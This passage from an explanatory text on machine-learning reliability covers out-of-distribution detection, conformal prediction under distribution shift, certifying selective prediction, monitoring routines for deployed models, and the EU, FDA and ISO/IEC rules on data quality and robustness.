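(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

If two temperature sensors have a correlation of 0.9 and their readings are given in standard deviations from the mean, the Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 2.1 when both read 2, but 8.9 when one reads 2 and the other −2. For normally distributed readings, 5% of distances exceed 2.4, so a detector with that threshold accepts a warm day and flags the disagreement, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The area of applicability used for forest maps is a similar method that measures the distance to the nearest training point.

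A model's own confidence can be a poor guide to whether an input resembles its training data. In a logistic model, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the linear score. An input with s = 2 gets a probability of 88%. An input ten times as far from the decision boundary has s = 20 and gets a probability of practically 100%, even if no training case was anywhere near it.

Out-of-distribution detectors miss errors on inputs that resemble the training data. In the X-ray example, all four combinations of scanner mark and disease sign occurred in training, so a detector would accept every patient at the new hospital even though the model would be wrong about half of them. A new wheat variety grown in ordinary weather causes the same problem for a yield model.

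If unfamiliar inputs are rare, most flags will also be false alarms, as in the screening programme described earlier.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single forecast into a range that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 80%. For a diagnosis, it gives a set of possible classes. Split conformal prediction works with any model and needs labelled calibration cases that the model has not trained on. The following example uses invented errors for a yield model on nine wheat fields.

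1. Compute the absolute error on each field, in tonnes per hectare, and sort them: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1 and 1.9.
2. Multiply the number of fields plus one by the desired coverage, and round up if necessary. Here, 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the 8th smallest error, which is 1.1.
4. Add and subtract it from each new forecast. A forecast of 7.0 tonnes becomes a range from 5.9 to 8.1.

The proof requires the ten fields (nine old and one new) to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely. I.i.d. data always satisfy this condition. The new field's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it cannot exceed 1.1. The proof does not require the model to be accurate, but a bad model produces wide ranges.

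The 80% is an average over all fields. If a tenth of the fields suffer from drought, the method could reach 80% overall while covering 87% of the other fields but only 17% of the dry ones.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If all errors double in a new region, for example, a range of ±1.1 covers only fields whose error would have been 0.55 or less in the old region. Five of the nine calibration fields had errors that small, so coverage drops to roughly 55%.

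### Weighted and adaptive versions

In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues published a version of conformal prediction for covariate shift. It gives each calibration case its importance weight, w(x). The new case also gets a weight, and its error is treated as infinite because the true error is unknown. The range then extends to the smallest error at which the cumulative weight reaches 80% of the total.

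Suppose the two largest errors came from dry fields, and the share of dry fields rises from 20% to 40%. Each dry field then gets a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and each of the others gets 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. For a new dry field, the weights of the nine fields and the new one sum to 7 × 0.75 + 2 × 2 + 2 = 11.25, and 80% of that is 9. Adding the weights from the smallest error up gives 7.25 at an error of 1.1 and 9.25 at 1.9, so the range widens from ±1.1 to ±1.9. If the share of dry fields rises to 60%, the weights of the nine fields sum to less than 80% of the total, and the range for a new dry field becomes infinite.

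Weighting restores the guarantee only if the weights are correct and p(y | x) has not changed. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no such assumption. It adjusts the permitted miss rate α after every outcome:

new α = old α + γ · (target miss rate − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.20 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α from 0.20 to 0.16 and widens the next range. A hit raises α to 0.21 and narrows it. After T outcomes, the observed miss rate differs from the target by at most 17/T in this example, whatever kind of shift occurs. That is 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes but 17 points after 100.

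The method needs outcomes soon after the predictions. Temperature forecasts can be checked the next day, but harvest forecasts can be checked only once a year. The guarantee also applies only to the long-run average, so misses may cluster in the first days of a heatwave, before the ranges have widened.

### Answering only when confident

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, and passes the other cases to a person. Raising the threshold usually increases precision (here, the share of answers that are correct) and lowers coverage (the share of cases the model answers).

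Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, study how many labelled cases are needed to certify a model's precision. Their test counts the errors among the calibration cases the model answered, and certifies the model if so few errors would be unlikely at the highest acceptable error rate. Certifying 90% precision with 95% confidence requires at least 29 answered cases, even if all are correct, because a model with 90% precision would have a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of getting all 29 right.

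Real models make errors, so they need more cases to pass certification than an error-free model would. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, it needs 179 answered cases for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying fifty patient groups at once takes 450 cases per group at that error rate and 13,407 per group if the true rate is 9%, numbers that a rural hospital could hardly supply.

Requiring higher precision also reduces the share of cases a model can answer. A network that identified seven kinds of skin lesion with 86% accuracy could answer every case at a certified precision of 80%, but only 52% of cases at 90%. With a separate certificate for each kind of lesion, it could answer 46% of cases at 90%.

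The certificate assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when this assumption fails, using written requests to a virtual assistant that had to recognise what the user wanted. The target was 90% precision. They created label shift by increasing the share of requests outside the assistant's scope to 30%, and concept shift by turning a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged.

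| Shift | Remedy | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | None | 75.3% | – |
| Label shift | Weights from the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Label shift | Estimated weights | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Concept shift, 5% of answers | Recalibration with new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Concept shift, 10% of answers | Recalibration with new labels | No answers | 0% |

Under label shift, one answer in four was wrong, although the old certificate was for 90% precision. Exact weights restored that precision, but the assistant then did not answer more than half of the requests. With estimated weights, which are what a hospital would usually have, precision stayed below 90%. Under concept shift, weights could not help because the requests had not changed. New labels worked for the smaller shift. For the larger one, the test produced no certificate, and in that situation the assistant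 is right to refuse to answer. The test probably failed because the error rate among confident answers was 10%, which left no margin below the permitted 10%.

The researchers created both shifts artificially, and the data are not medical, so the percentages will not carry over to a hospital. The order of difficulty should still hold there, because it follows from the information available to each remedy.

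Monitoring was too slow to protect users. With labels for 5% of the traffic, a monitor detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time.

### A monitoring routine

For every prediction, users should log:

- the input or its embedding, with the time, site and device
- missing or implausible values and the versions of the model and data software, which help to identify pipeline faults
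- the predicted probability, and whether the model withheld its answer
- what the person in charge decided, and the true outcome once known

They also need labels for a random sample of all cases. If doctors check only the patients a model has flagged, they won't find the patients it missed. Sampling suspicious cases more heavily is efficient as long as the analysis corrects for it. Suppose a drift detector flags 100 of 1,000 images. Experts label 50 of these and find 15 errors, then label 45 of the other 900 and find 2. Each flagged image in the sample stands for 2 images and each unflagged one for 20, so the estimated number of errors is 15 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 70, or 7%. The uncorrected rate would be 17 out of 95, or 18%.

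Users need more labelled cases to detect a smaller drop in accuracy. Detecting a drop from 90% to 85% takes about 250 cases, if users accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the drop. Detecting a drop from 90% to 87.5% takes about 950. At 20 labels a week, collecting enough cases would take about three months for the larger drop and almost a year for the smaller one.

Checking repeatedly increases the risk of false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. At the 0.1% level the chance is 5%, but each test needs more labels to detect the same drop in performance.

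Users should decide in advance what each finding will trigger, because it is tempting to explain away a bad result afterwards.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Inputs have shifted, but accuracy on labelled cases has not | Keep the model in use and label more cases |
| AUROC is stable, but the probabilities are wrong | Recalibrate |
| AUROC has fallen | Send more cases to people, and fine-tune or retrain |
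| Important inputs are missing or in the wrong unit | Suspend the model until the data are repaired |
| Errors exceed the agreed safety limit | Withdraw the model and return to the previous procedure |

An organization can withdraw a failing model only if the procedure it replaced still exists. A hospital that has dismissed or retrained the staff who used to read the scans cannot switch the model off immediately.

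### European and American rules

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current text. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Developers must look for gaps in the data and take into account the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A developer who trains a diagnostic model at city hospitals and sells it to rural ones would have to address that difference. The Commission's summary on the same page states without qualification that data must be free of errors, which is stricter than the law and impossible to achieve.

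According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be appropriately accurate and robust and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example with backup plans, and protect it where appropriate against adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article sets no numerical limits and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

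These requirements do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| System | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk uses, such as employment, credit and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
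| AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit requirements where product law already gives equal protection. Models that forecast harvests or map biomass will usually not be classed as high-risk.

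In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Retraining a model can be such a change. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows manufacturers to make changes without another review if they follow a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has authorised. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. A plan could, for example, permit recalibration at each hospital and specify the test data and minimum performance. The law also lets the FDA require notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

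### ISO/IEC 24029

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. *Towards Trustworthy Machine Learning in Production* (Bayram and Ahmed, 2024) quotes an ISO/IEC definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any condition", which no model could satisfy. A draft of the series' third part, which ISO/IEC (2025) circulated for comment, makes the requirement testable by requiring developers to name the disturbances they expect, set thresholds and justify them. Developers must test each disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations, such as poor light with a blurred lens.

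Once a network is in use, its operators must regularly collect representative data and test the network on them against the same thresholds, more often if the risk is higher. If the network keeps learning, they must test it on both old and new data, so that they notice if it improves on one but gets worse on the other. The draft also recommends a new check when developers move a network to hardware with different numerical precision. It lets developers choose the thresholds, so two models could both pass with very different losses in performance.
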